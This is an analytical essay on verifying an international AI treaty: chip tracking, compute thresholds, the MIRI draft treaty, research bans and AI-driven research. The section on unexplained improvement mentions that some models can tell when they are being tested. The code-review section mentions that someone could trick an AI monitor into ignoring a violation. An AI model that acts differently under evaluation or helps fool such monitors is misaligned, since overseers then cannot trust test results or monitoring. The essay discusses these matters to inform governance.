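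After the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists had little or no pay, and other governments feared that they would sell their skills. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid the scientists to do civilian research instead. It supported tens of thousands of people over two decades. Nobody can show how many would otherwise have worked for a foreign weapons programme, and some critics suspected that the grants helped keep Russian weapons institutes running. Russia left in 2015, and the center's headquarters moved to Kazakhstan.

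WHO's control over smallpox remains the strongest international example, but it depends on unusual conditions. Two governments hold all known samples of the virus, both want other countries to accept their research as legitimate, and neither wants anyone else to have a sample. No sample of mirror bacteria exists to guard. Kalra and colleagues think secrecy would not work either, because the materials and skills are too widespread, and they want the United States to begin with open scientific cooperation with China. Each country would have to adopt any funding ban itself and pass separate laws to cover private donors.

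## AI chips as the controlled material

AI, unlike mirror life, depends on equipment that governments can already control. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" therefore tend to treat chips much as the IAEA treats uranium.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for controlling chips instead of data, algorithms or finished models. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs a lot of power. Governments can deny people access to the chips. Developers can count the operations in a run, which gives a rough measure of how capable the model will be.

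Koopmanschap and Barten explain in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the AI chip supply chain depends on unusually few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

AI chips are also expensive and use a lot of power. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Each chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can photograph the transmission lines and cooling equipment that such a site requires.

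Some governments already use training compute to decide when legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report their largest training runs, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on the companies' own figures, and Ansari notes that neither included an independent technical way to check them.

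### Following a chip from the factory

A full system of control would have four steps:

1. Inspectors record every new chip at the factory and follow it through packaging, testing and installation.
2. Governments find the chips that companies have already sold. Owners declare what they have, and officials compare the declarations with sales records.
3. Owners keep their chips in declared data centres, where inspectors count them and cameras watch for removals.
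4. Inspectors check what the chips are doing, because the same chip can run an old model legally or help to train a forbidden one.

Tracking new chips is probably the easiest part. If inspectors could not monitor a factory, governments could shut it, and there are few enough factories to make this practical. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips. That could change if simpler chips became good enough for dangerous training.

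Finding chips that companies have already sold is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Epoch identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips. It used public information and looked only for large sites, so a government that could demand sales records would do much better.

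Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. The smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary building, and there are many more ordinary buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations came to require less compute, the search for hidden chips would be the first part of the system to fail.

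But if production tracking worked, governments would need to do this search only once, because no new chips could go missing. A hidden stock would also lose much of its value, since owners usually replace AI chips after a few years, whereas plutonium remains usable for millennia.

Inspectors might eventually be able to check a chip's location remotely by having a server send it a coded question and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip was within 1,500 km. The owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel and physical inspection as established. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the method's main weakness is that someone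 could extract the secret key that identifies the chip and use it to fake a location.

### Checking what the chips do

An inspector can learn most of what matters about stored uranium by checking that its seal is unbroken, but chips in a sealed room could still be training a forbidden model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that data centres declare all the work their chips have done. Inspectors would check that the declared work was real and that it used enough of the chips' capacity to leave too little for a secret training run.

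Suppose a site has 1,000 H100s and a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Running at half their top speed, the chips can perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year. Inspectors would have to account for about 97 percent of those operations to rule out a forbidden run spread over the year. With 10,000 chips, they would have to account for 99.7 percent. The IAEA has the same difficulty at large plutonium plants.

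Inspectors could check a declaration by repeating a sample of the declared work on another computer and seeing whether the results match. Both governments would have to trust that this computer wouldn't leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart say would be very difficult to achieve. Inspectors could also attach devices that record the data passing between chips or the power they use.

Scher and Thiergart see promise in a cruder method: limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips constantly exchange large amounts of data during training, but chips that are only running a finished model (inference) can work in small groups and send out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and give each group a connection fast enough for text but too slow for training across groups. They would not need to see anyone's code. However,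 128 H100s could perform 10^24 operations on their own in about three months, so a treaty that limited training to that amount would need smaller groups or additional checks.

The tools that Ansari, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart discuss are at very different stages:

| Tool | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Usable now |
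| Cloud companies' billing records | Who rented chips, and for how long | Usable now, but only for rented chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden chips or false declarations | Usable now, with unknown reliability |
| Software that recognises training from power and network data | Whether chips are training a model | 95 percent accurate with cooperative owners, but largely untested against cheats |
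| Limits on connections between chips | That chips cannot join a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Repeating declared work | Whether a declaration is true | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | No working prototype |

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years to get them into enough chips. By then, chip production may have spread to more countries. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most are generally the least mature.

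*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that governments need not wait for new verification technology, because the United States and China could give auditors full access to the major AI companies. This seems right for known companies and sites. Governments would give up some secrecy, since an auditor who can see everything can also learn how a rival trains its models. Much of the technology under development is meant to prevent that loss. Access to known companies would also do little to find undeclared chips.

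### The draft treaty's limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, turned these ideas into detailed rules in November 2025. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sorts training runs by size:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
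- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.

The upper limit is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The treaty would let people keep using these models, partly because anyone can already download many of them, but it would cap further training of them at 10^23 FLOP.

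Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to gather these clusters and would then update their registers every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count until inspectors had certified its destruction. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would stop making AI chips. If inspectors could not tell what a declared cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

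The 16-chip limit is based on how long that many chips would take to complete a large training run. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, the less precise of two common formats. At half that speed, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would take about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10^22 operations, where training requires approval, and about two years to reach 10^24, where it is banned. A small group with an undeclared cluster could therefore do a week of training that should have had approval, but a banned run would take impractically long.

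The appendix repeats the calculation for other sizes and estimates how long governments would need to register all the clusters of each size:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | All such clusters registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
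| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The hardest cases are clusters of around 100 chips. One of these could complete a banned run in four months and would fit in a small room. Smaller clusters may be quite difficult to find, according to the draft agreement. Epoch's worldwide total is about 200,000 times as large as a 100-chip cluster. Inspectors can count chips exactly, but they would depend heavily on honest sales records and on people willing to report a hidden site.

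An owner could also try to split a large cluster into pieces small enough to be legal. The draft treaty therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections or work together on a task. Inspectors could check location fairly easily. Checking whether chips work together would be harder, because inspectors would have to discover that computers in different buildings were exchanging data for training.

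### How better algorithms erode the limit

Algorithmic progress weakens any fixed limit on compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today will take 10^22 after about 4.2 years, because 3^4.2 is about 100. At that point, 16 undeclared chips could train it in a week.

The same reduction in compute would affect the limit on cluster size. To keep the same capability out of reach of undeclared chips, governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit at the same rate. The table gives the time for three possible rates:

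| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a 10^24 FLOP model needs only 10^22 | Years until the 16-chip limit must fall to one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 1 |

Nobody knows the rate precisely. The draft treaty takes its figure of 3-fold a year from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. Their range was five to 14 months, so the hundredfold fall could take from 2.8 to 7.8 years. Some later estimates are much higher, at around 6-fold or even 16-fold a year.

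The estimates differ partly because some researchers measure how well a model predicts text and others measure its test scores. Researchers also disagree about whether to count improvements in training data. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues found that one invention, the transformer (the design behind most current language models), had cut the compute needed about 7-fold, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress.

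All of these rates are for a world without a treaty. A ban on large training runs would probably slow algorithmic progress, because researchers could no longer test their ideas at full scale. It would be unlikely to stop progress altogether, since many useful ideas can be tested on only a few chips.

How much this matters also depends on how much compute a dangerous model would need, which is even less certain. Today's models at 10^24 FLOP are not the ones that worry the drafters most. Suppose a truly dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP with current methods. Better methods would have to cut that amount a thousandfold to reach the draft treaty's upper limit, which would take about 6.3 years if the requirement fell 3-fold a year, but only 2.5 years if it fell 16-fold. The limit therefore delays dangerous models, but nobody knows for how long.

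The draft treaty lets its technical body lower the thresholds quickly, and it also restricts research on better algorithms. Lowering the thresholds forever would not work, because inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. The drafters doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

### Chips and fissile material compared

Chips are easier to control than plutonium in some ways. They have serial numbers, they go out of date, and almost nobody can make the best ones. But several other differences make an inspector's job harder.

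The most basic difference between AI chips and plutonium is that chips have far more legitimate uses. Hospitals, banks and universities all use AI chips, whereas few organisations have any reason to own separated plutonium. The draft treaty borrows the American consultants' 1946 solution by making undeclared clusters illegal whatever they are used for, but inspectors would still have to judge how people were using the chips at declared sites.

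Once a training run has succeeded, seizing the chips achieves less than seizing plutonium would, because someone may already have copied the model's weights. A control on training therefore has to work before the run is finished, whereas the IAEA can still help by finding plutonium after a reactor has made it.

Unlike plutonium, chips can be used remotely, so a company can rent computing power from a data centre on another continent. This could help inspectors, because the data centre's owner can check who the customers are and cut them off. A customer can evade the checks by renting a little computing power from each of several owners, so Ansari thinks the owners would have to share information.

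Another gap is that the FLOP limits cover training but not inference, and a finished model may perform better if it uses more compute on each question. Once a dangerous model exists, a treaty would have to control the chips that run it as well as those that train new ones. Baker and colleagues warn that even small-scale use of a leading model might be dangerous, but most of their methods apply only to thousands of chips working for months.

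Finally, distributed training could make the chips' location matter less. Developers are learning to train one model across several sites, and Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. Slow connections leave chips idle some of the time, but a government trying to cheat might accept that. A bomb-maker who collects plutonium in small amounts must eventually bring it together, whereas the chips can stay where they are.

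### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Some critics think these differences make the comparison misleading. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and that it has no input as controllable as plutonium. It also argues that AI's strategic value rises gradually as the technology improves, whereas a country either has a nuclear bomb or does not. The article recommends bodies that, like the International Civil Aviation Organization, set standards for the safe use of widely available technology.

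The argument about controllable inputs is the strongest of these. TSMC and ASML dominate their markets today, but Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for the best chips. Supporters of chip controls mostly accept this, but reply that the controls would still work for some years and that governments should act before production spreads.

The argument about gradual value is less damaging than it seems, because if a slightly larger secret training run brings only a slight advantage, a treaty can tolerate some cheating and verification does not have to be perfect. Small violations would matter much more if one more run could give its owner a decisive lead. AI Frontiers treats superintelligence of this kind as an unproven idea, while the draft treaty exists because its drafters expect it. Much of the dispute about the analogy depends on whether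 such superintelligence will arrive.

Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds. Many works in her review use nuclear history to describe strategic problems, draw lessons from failures such as the Baruch Plan, or make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. None of these uses requires chips to resemble plutonium closely. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that an inspectorate for chips would work.

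*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* defends the comparison more directly. Uranium enrichment sites are hard to hide, and when a government keeps inspectors out of one, other governments can apply pressure without knowing exactly what happens inside. They could treat a large data centre the same way. This would work for sites with 10,000 or more chips, which satellites can find, but much less well for a hidden room with a hundred chips.

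Standards bodies would not restrict development. Aviation regulators, for example, help make aircraft safe but do not try to stop anyone from building faster ones. A government can use that model to get AI companies to handle loan applications fairly, but to stop a particular training run it needs some control over the people, the methods or the chips.

### What export controls have shown

The best practical evidence comes from American export controls. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, defined by how fast they calculated and exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers, which calculated about as fast as an H100 but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3. The government extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023, but companies had already bought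 large numbers of the chips.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of about 140,000. The draft agreement suggests a total of 100,000 to 1 million smuggled H100s but gives no source. Even 100,000 H100s in one place could exceed the draft treaty's upper limit in under three hours, although smuggled chips are presumably spread among many buyers.

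Ansari points out that the controls depend on officials being able to check who is using a chip after its sale, but provide no way to do it. A company in a third country can order servers, pass the first checks and resell them. Smuggling on this scale shows what happens when nobody tracks chips after they leave the seller. It is weaker evidence about how a treaty would work if China joined, because Chinese officials would then be helping to find the chips. But if the Chinese government decided to cheat, it could hide chips much better than a smuggler can.

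The controls have probably slowed Chinese companies, but nobody can observe how they would have done with unlimited chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. Yet the paper proposing the draft treaty estimated in late 2025 that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The controls seem to have limited how many models Chinese companies could train and serve more than how good the best ones were.

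Export controls have also given China a strong reason to make its own chips. AI Frontiers argues that, for this reason, export controls on a general-purpose technology provide only a temporary lead. Huawei already sells AI chips, but researchers who took one apart in 2024 found a component from TSMC, which was not supposed to supply the company.

American policy has not been steady either. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, which has more memory than the H100, to approved customers in China. A government can loosen its own export controls at any time, so they are a poor substitute for a treaty if other countries are expected to give something up in return.

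Export controls could help prepare for an international agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes using them to test tools such as remote location checks, which would help customs officials find diverted chips right away. A trial would show how often honest owners set off false alarms and whether smugglers could fake a location. It would show less about how well the tools would work against a government with its own chip engineers.

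## Restricting research on AI algorithms

A limit on chips does not stop researchers from finding ways to train better models on the chips that remain legal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore also proposes banning much of the research on AI methods. The paper acknowledges that "restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea", but argues that there is no alternative, because better algorithms would make a fixed limit on compute less and less effective.

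One big invention could undermine the limit quickly and with little warning. The drafters also worry about alternatives to deep learning, the method of training large neural networks used to build today's leading models. If one worked, it would probably need far fewer chips, so chip inspectors might notice nothing unusual.

Slowing research would not keep chip limits effective forever. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how cheap AI models catch up with expensive ones. It concludes that they keep catching up in the long run unless the progress that developers share falls to zero, though they could do so much more slowly if companies kept their methods secret. A research ban that let some shared progress continue would therefore only delay the catching up, and its value would depend on how much time governments needed.

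### What the draft treaty would ban

Article VIII of the draft treaty covers research that would "materially advance" the world towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, or that would make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable, or greatly reduce the compute needed to develop them
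- methods for training models across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for getting around the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The draft treaty's research ban includes chip design partly because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. The treaty would also let its technical body extend the ban to other approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain.

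A division of that technical body would classify all of this research as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and let the division review it. Governments could not do prohibited research themselves and would have to prevent anyone in their jurisdiction from doing it. The draft does not say which projects belong in which category, so a laboratory could not tell from the treaty alone whether an experiment was prohibited.

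The draft would still allow, and encourages, research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. A team could presumably keep improving a model that finds tumours in scans. If the same team discovered a way to train any large model with a tenth of the compute, it would probably be breaking the rules, even if it had tested the method only on scans.

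Governments would also be barred from helping with prohibited research in other countries, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. The drafters wanted all three governments to be responsible when a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. These rules go well beyond export controls, which mostly leave a company free to do the same research at home.

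### Watching the researchers

Under Article IX, each government would need an agency that knew which researchers were working near the forbidden subjects, explained the rules to them and punished violations. The agency would also run a secure system for reporting forbidden methods discovered by accident during legal work. The drafters suggest in a footnote that governments could consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

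Governments would not have to take each other's word for any of this. Article IX lists three checks that the technical body could use:

- American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do the forbidden research or who work in neighbouring fields.
- The body could keep track of where these people work. A group of well-known specialists who all left their jobs without explanation would be a warning sign.
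- Auditors from the two countries could work full time inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies.

A researcher's own government could send a representative to interviews to guard against misconduct by the foreign officials. But a researcher who knew about a secret government project would be unlikely to mention it in front of that representative. Inspectors in Iraq had a similar problem until they could speak to people other than the official spokesperson on each subject.

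Whether governments could monitor the researchers who develop leading AI models depends on how many there are. The drafters added up the contributors named in publications on six leading models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and got 2,708. They estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 researchers, after allowing for companies that publish no such lists. Far fewer may be essential to developing a leading model. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop one.

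The number grows quickly under looser definitions. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main chip companies employ around a million, although most of them do not design or make AI chips. A government could probably keep track of 5,000 people without much trouble, but it would struggle with 70,000, and many talented newcomers would not be on any list.

### Scher's 28 mechanisms

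Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) is the most detailed study of how to check compliance with such a ban. Scher, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, lists 28 mechanisms in four groups and ranks them within each group by informally weighing their benefits against their drawbacks.

| What the mechanisms deal with | Number | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
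| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Code review by AI | Secure workplaces without personal devices |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods | Letting chips run only approved models |
| The spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Securing existing algorithms and data |

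Five of the 28 measures, such as having national leaders publicly condemn secret projects, only make cheating less likely or more difficult. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find a secret project. He prefers automated checks for known organisations, which can search a lot of code without showing it to a foreign inspector.

Scher's model for encouraging whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations and offer informants and their families asylum. It does not promise rewards, because governments might object to other countries paying their citizens to inform on them. There is good reason to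 put whistleblowers first, since insiders exposed Biopreparat and the Novichok programme, although both programmes had been running for many years by then.

A tip is more useful if inspectors can follow it up. The draft treaty would give them access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only if its executive council agreed unanimously. At first the council's only members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches instead.

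**Code review.** An AI system would read a declared company's code, experiment records and research documents, and report only possible violations to inspectors, such as a new training algorithm. Inspectors would have to be sure that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI system into ignoring a violation. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs, but they usually want the tools to work, while a company hiding a violation would not.

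**Checking training runs for new methods.** This mechanism is meant for a group that does forbidden research on a small hidden cluster and then needs far more chips to use what it has found. Nearly all the large clusters would be under monitoring, so the group would have to bring its discovery to the inspectors. The check would work roughly as follows:

1. The authorities make a list of the training methods that people knew before the ban.
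2. Anyone who wants to train a model on monitored chips, perhaps above a certain size, submits all the code.
3. Reviewers, mostly software, compare the methods in the code with the list.
4. If they find a new method that could improve general-purpose AI, they refuse the run and investigate where the method came from.

An unlisted method would itself be evidence of forbidden research, so inspectors would not need to find the hidden laboratory or prove intent. The American consultants of 1946 had the same idea for uranium mines. The list would be difficult to compile, though, because companies keep many of their best methods secret. They would have to disclose these methods or risk having their ordinary work mistaken for a violation. The check would also miss a group that found a method good enough to train a dangerous model on its own hidden chips.

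**Unexplained improvement.** Inspectors could also test new models regularly. If compute and methods are both frozen, models should stop improving, so a clear improvement would suggest that someone had broken a rule. Material accountancy works the same way, except that inspectors look for unexplained losses rather than gains. Measurements of AI models are much less reliable, however, because nobody can predict precisely how capable a model should be from what went into it, and some models can now tell when they are being tested. Scher would therefore treat a surprising result only as a reason to investigate.

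Scher guesses that a ban would reduce the effort going into leading AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. He is also unsure how easy verification would be. He worries most about secret data centres, because a group with one could run experiments without facing the checks on declared chips.

### How small an experiment can be

Small secret data centres are harder to find than large ones, so it matters how much compute researchers need to discover a better algorithm. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed no more than eight H100s. He identified 36 innovations in how developers train these two open models. For each, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total number of operations in its experiments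 and the speed of the hardware.

The transformer is an example of an innovation that took little computing power to develop. Its inventors trained all the models in their 2017 paper on machines with eight older chips each, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. The experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which one H100 at half speed could repeat in less than a day.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and did not require training a full model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training data and calculations over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A limit on the number of chips would have affected this work, even though a limit on total operations would not.

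Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He works at the institute that drafted the treaty, and his result supports its case for banning research, but he also describes several weaknesses in his method:

- He counted only the experiments in the published papers. The researchers may have used much more compute on ideas that failed, and others may have used more again to confirm that an idea worked in large models.
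- He could not include the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which do research on the largest scale.
- He left out what developers do after the main training run, such as teaching a model to reason through problems.
- Researchers with few chips would probably learn to use them more efficiently, so past experiments may have used more compute than they needed.

The first two weaknesses suggest that leading research is easier to detect than his figures imply, and the last suggests that it is harder. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the total also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the typical one would take 10^24 operations by 2028, as many as the draft treaty allows in a single training run. But researchers tend to use whatever chips they have, so the trend may reflect AI companies' growing wealth more than the compute new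 ideas require.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that a small hidden team would struggle, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then trained small models with and without various innovations from that period to see where the gains had come from.

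Most of the innovations achieved surprisingly little. Together, those tested made small models only about eight times as efficient. Multiplying their separate gains would give a factor of nearly 22, so some of the gains overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute, from about 8-fold when both designs had to reach a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. They extended the trend to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated an advantage of about 350-fold for early transformers. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, which also matters more in large models, added a further 3.7-fold gain. These two changes account for 88 percent of the progress the researchers could explain, measured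 on a logarithmic scale.

If this is right, a limit on training runs would itself slow research, because researchers would miss many of the gains and find it harder to recognise the best ideas. The earlier estimates of erosion would also be somewhat too pessimistic. Gundlach and colleagues' total implies that the compute needed fell about 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold fall would take about six years, compared with about four at the usual estimate of 3-fold a year.

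But the study's largest transformer had only 29 million weights, while leading models have hundreds of billions, so the 350-fold figure is a very long extrapolation. LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning. About a 6.5-fold gain remains unexplained, and the study doesn't cover improvements in training data or anything since 2023.

The two studies are more compatible than they first appear. Inventing the transformer took little compute, but most of its value appeared only when companies used far more. A hidden team with eight chips might therefore discover an equally important algorithm without being able to benefit much from it. This is only partly reassuring, because the team would see an 8-fold advantage in small models and know it had found something important. It could then save the idea for later or take it to a government with more chips.

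### When AI does the research

Most of these checks assume that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of it, perhaps all, by the time any treaty takes effect. A secret project now needs skilled people and chips. Once AI can replace the people, such a project would need only the chips and a copy of a capable model.

This would weaken the checks that Scher thinks work best against secret projects. If a government employs 500 researchers, any of them might talk, and their absence from conferences and ordinary jobs might attract attention. A dozen trusted engineers running thousands of copies of an AI model would be much less conspicuous. Interviews and employment records would reveal little about such a project, so detecting it would depend almost entirely on finding its chips.

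Automation also makes some monitoring easier, because inspectors can record everything an AI system does on a declared chip. Few people would accept such recording of human researchers. Companies already scan conversations with their models for attempts to make weapons, and they could scan for AI research too. But users could disguise the research as something harmless, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Scher thinks scanning would give strong assurance only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

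Governments could also try to stop anyone from developing models that are good at AI research. Scher gives the example of limiting code to 5 percent of a model's training data and requiring a low score on tests of AI research. However, no test can currently prove that a model lacks an ability, because someone may later find a better way to bring it out. Governments also cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The treaty's drafters thought in 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance AI research substantially, so they concentrated on training.

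That assumption is now much weaker. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the recent evidence. In one survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and the AI company Anthropic reported a figure of about 4 for its own staff. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. People are often poor judges of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the size of these gains is hard to interpret, but the trend is clearly upwards.

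They also estimate whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more chips or people. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Their rough figures suggest that 15 percent more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15 percent more efficient, which raises the index by about one point (0.15 × 6.5). So if a one-point gain increases research effort by at least 15 percent, it leads to another gain at least as large, and progress speeds up by itself.

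They estimate the actual increase at about 9 percent, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. At that rate, each point of improvement leads to only about 0.6 of another (0.09 × 6.5), so the effect fades. They warn that the estimate is very rough and that the increase has been growing, so AI could pass the threshold soon.

This calculation, with its fixed number of chips, is especially relevant to a treaty because a hidden project could not easily get more. At 9 percent, the project's AI researchers would help it but would not set off runaway progress. A shortage of chips for experiments might slow it further. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, much of it experiments. AI researchers would not make a small hidden cluster very dangerous if they need experiments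 on that scale, but they might if they learn to choose experiments much better than people do. No published evidence shows which is more likely.

### Objections to a ban

**The boundary is vague.** Article VIII depends on words such as "significantly" and "dramatically", and gives no numbers. Many advances in general-purpose AI begin as attempts to solve a narrow problem, and nobody can reliably predict what a research project will lead to. To keep honest researchers from breaking the rules by accident, the technical body could answer their questions, and Scher suggests that high-risk laboratories register their plans in advance. The body would need its power to change the definitions as the field developed, but a project could then become illegal halfway through. Governments could reduce the uncertainty by banning every training method not on an approved list, at least for larger runs. This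 rule would be much easier to follow and enforce, but it would stop a lot of harmless work.

**It could block safety research.** The drafters would lift the restrictions only once researchers had shown for years that they could solve alignment problems, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. But safety research and capabilities research overlap. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers was partly a safety technique, but it also helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. A strict ban could therefore delay the research needed to lift it. Classifying such research as controlled would let it continue under supervision, and some of it can be done on existing models.

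Some people hope instead to have AI do the alignment research, which would require more capable models and perhaps only a short pause. The drafters reply that relying on early systems would be an irresponsible gamble, because they might fail to solve the problem or be misaligned themselves. The drafters are right that nobody has shown this plan would work, but nobody has shown that human researchers would solve the problem during a long pause either.

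The ban on publishing and teaching restricts speech, so it would face a serious challenge in the United States, where a treaty cannot override the Constitution. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the government can ban publication of "born secret" information or encryption code. The drafters acknowledge this uncertainty but still suggest that governments begin by restricting publication and funding. Funding is a good place to start, since a government need not pay for research it considers dangerous. For privately funded work, a ban on running certain experiments would probably be easier to defend in court than a ban on describing them, but it would be weaker because ideas could still spread.

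**It requires surveillance.** Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers, sting operations and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening employees. He warns that governments could use some of these tools for political repression. The drafters answer that the present course is more dangerous, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That reply will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, since everyone else will see certain harm in exchange for a speculative benefit. Automated checks that report only violations would reduce the harm in countries with independent courts, but they would do little to protect a researcher whose government wanted an excuse to arrest them.

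**Restricting algorithm research gives up benefits.** Better algorithms make AI cheaper as well as more powerful, and the exemption for specific applications would not cover improvements that come from better general-purpose models. Barnett accepts that restrictions would delay the benefits along with the risks, but thinks this is probably worth it. How much is lost depends heavily on how long the ban lasts, and the drafters say it could last decades.

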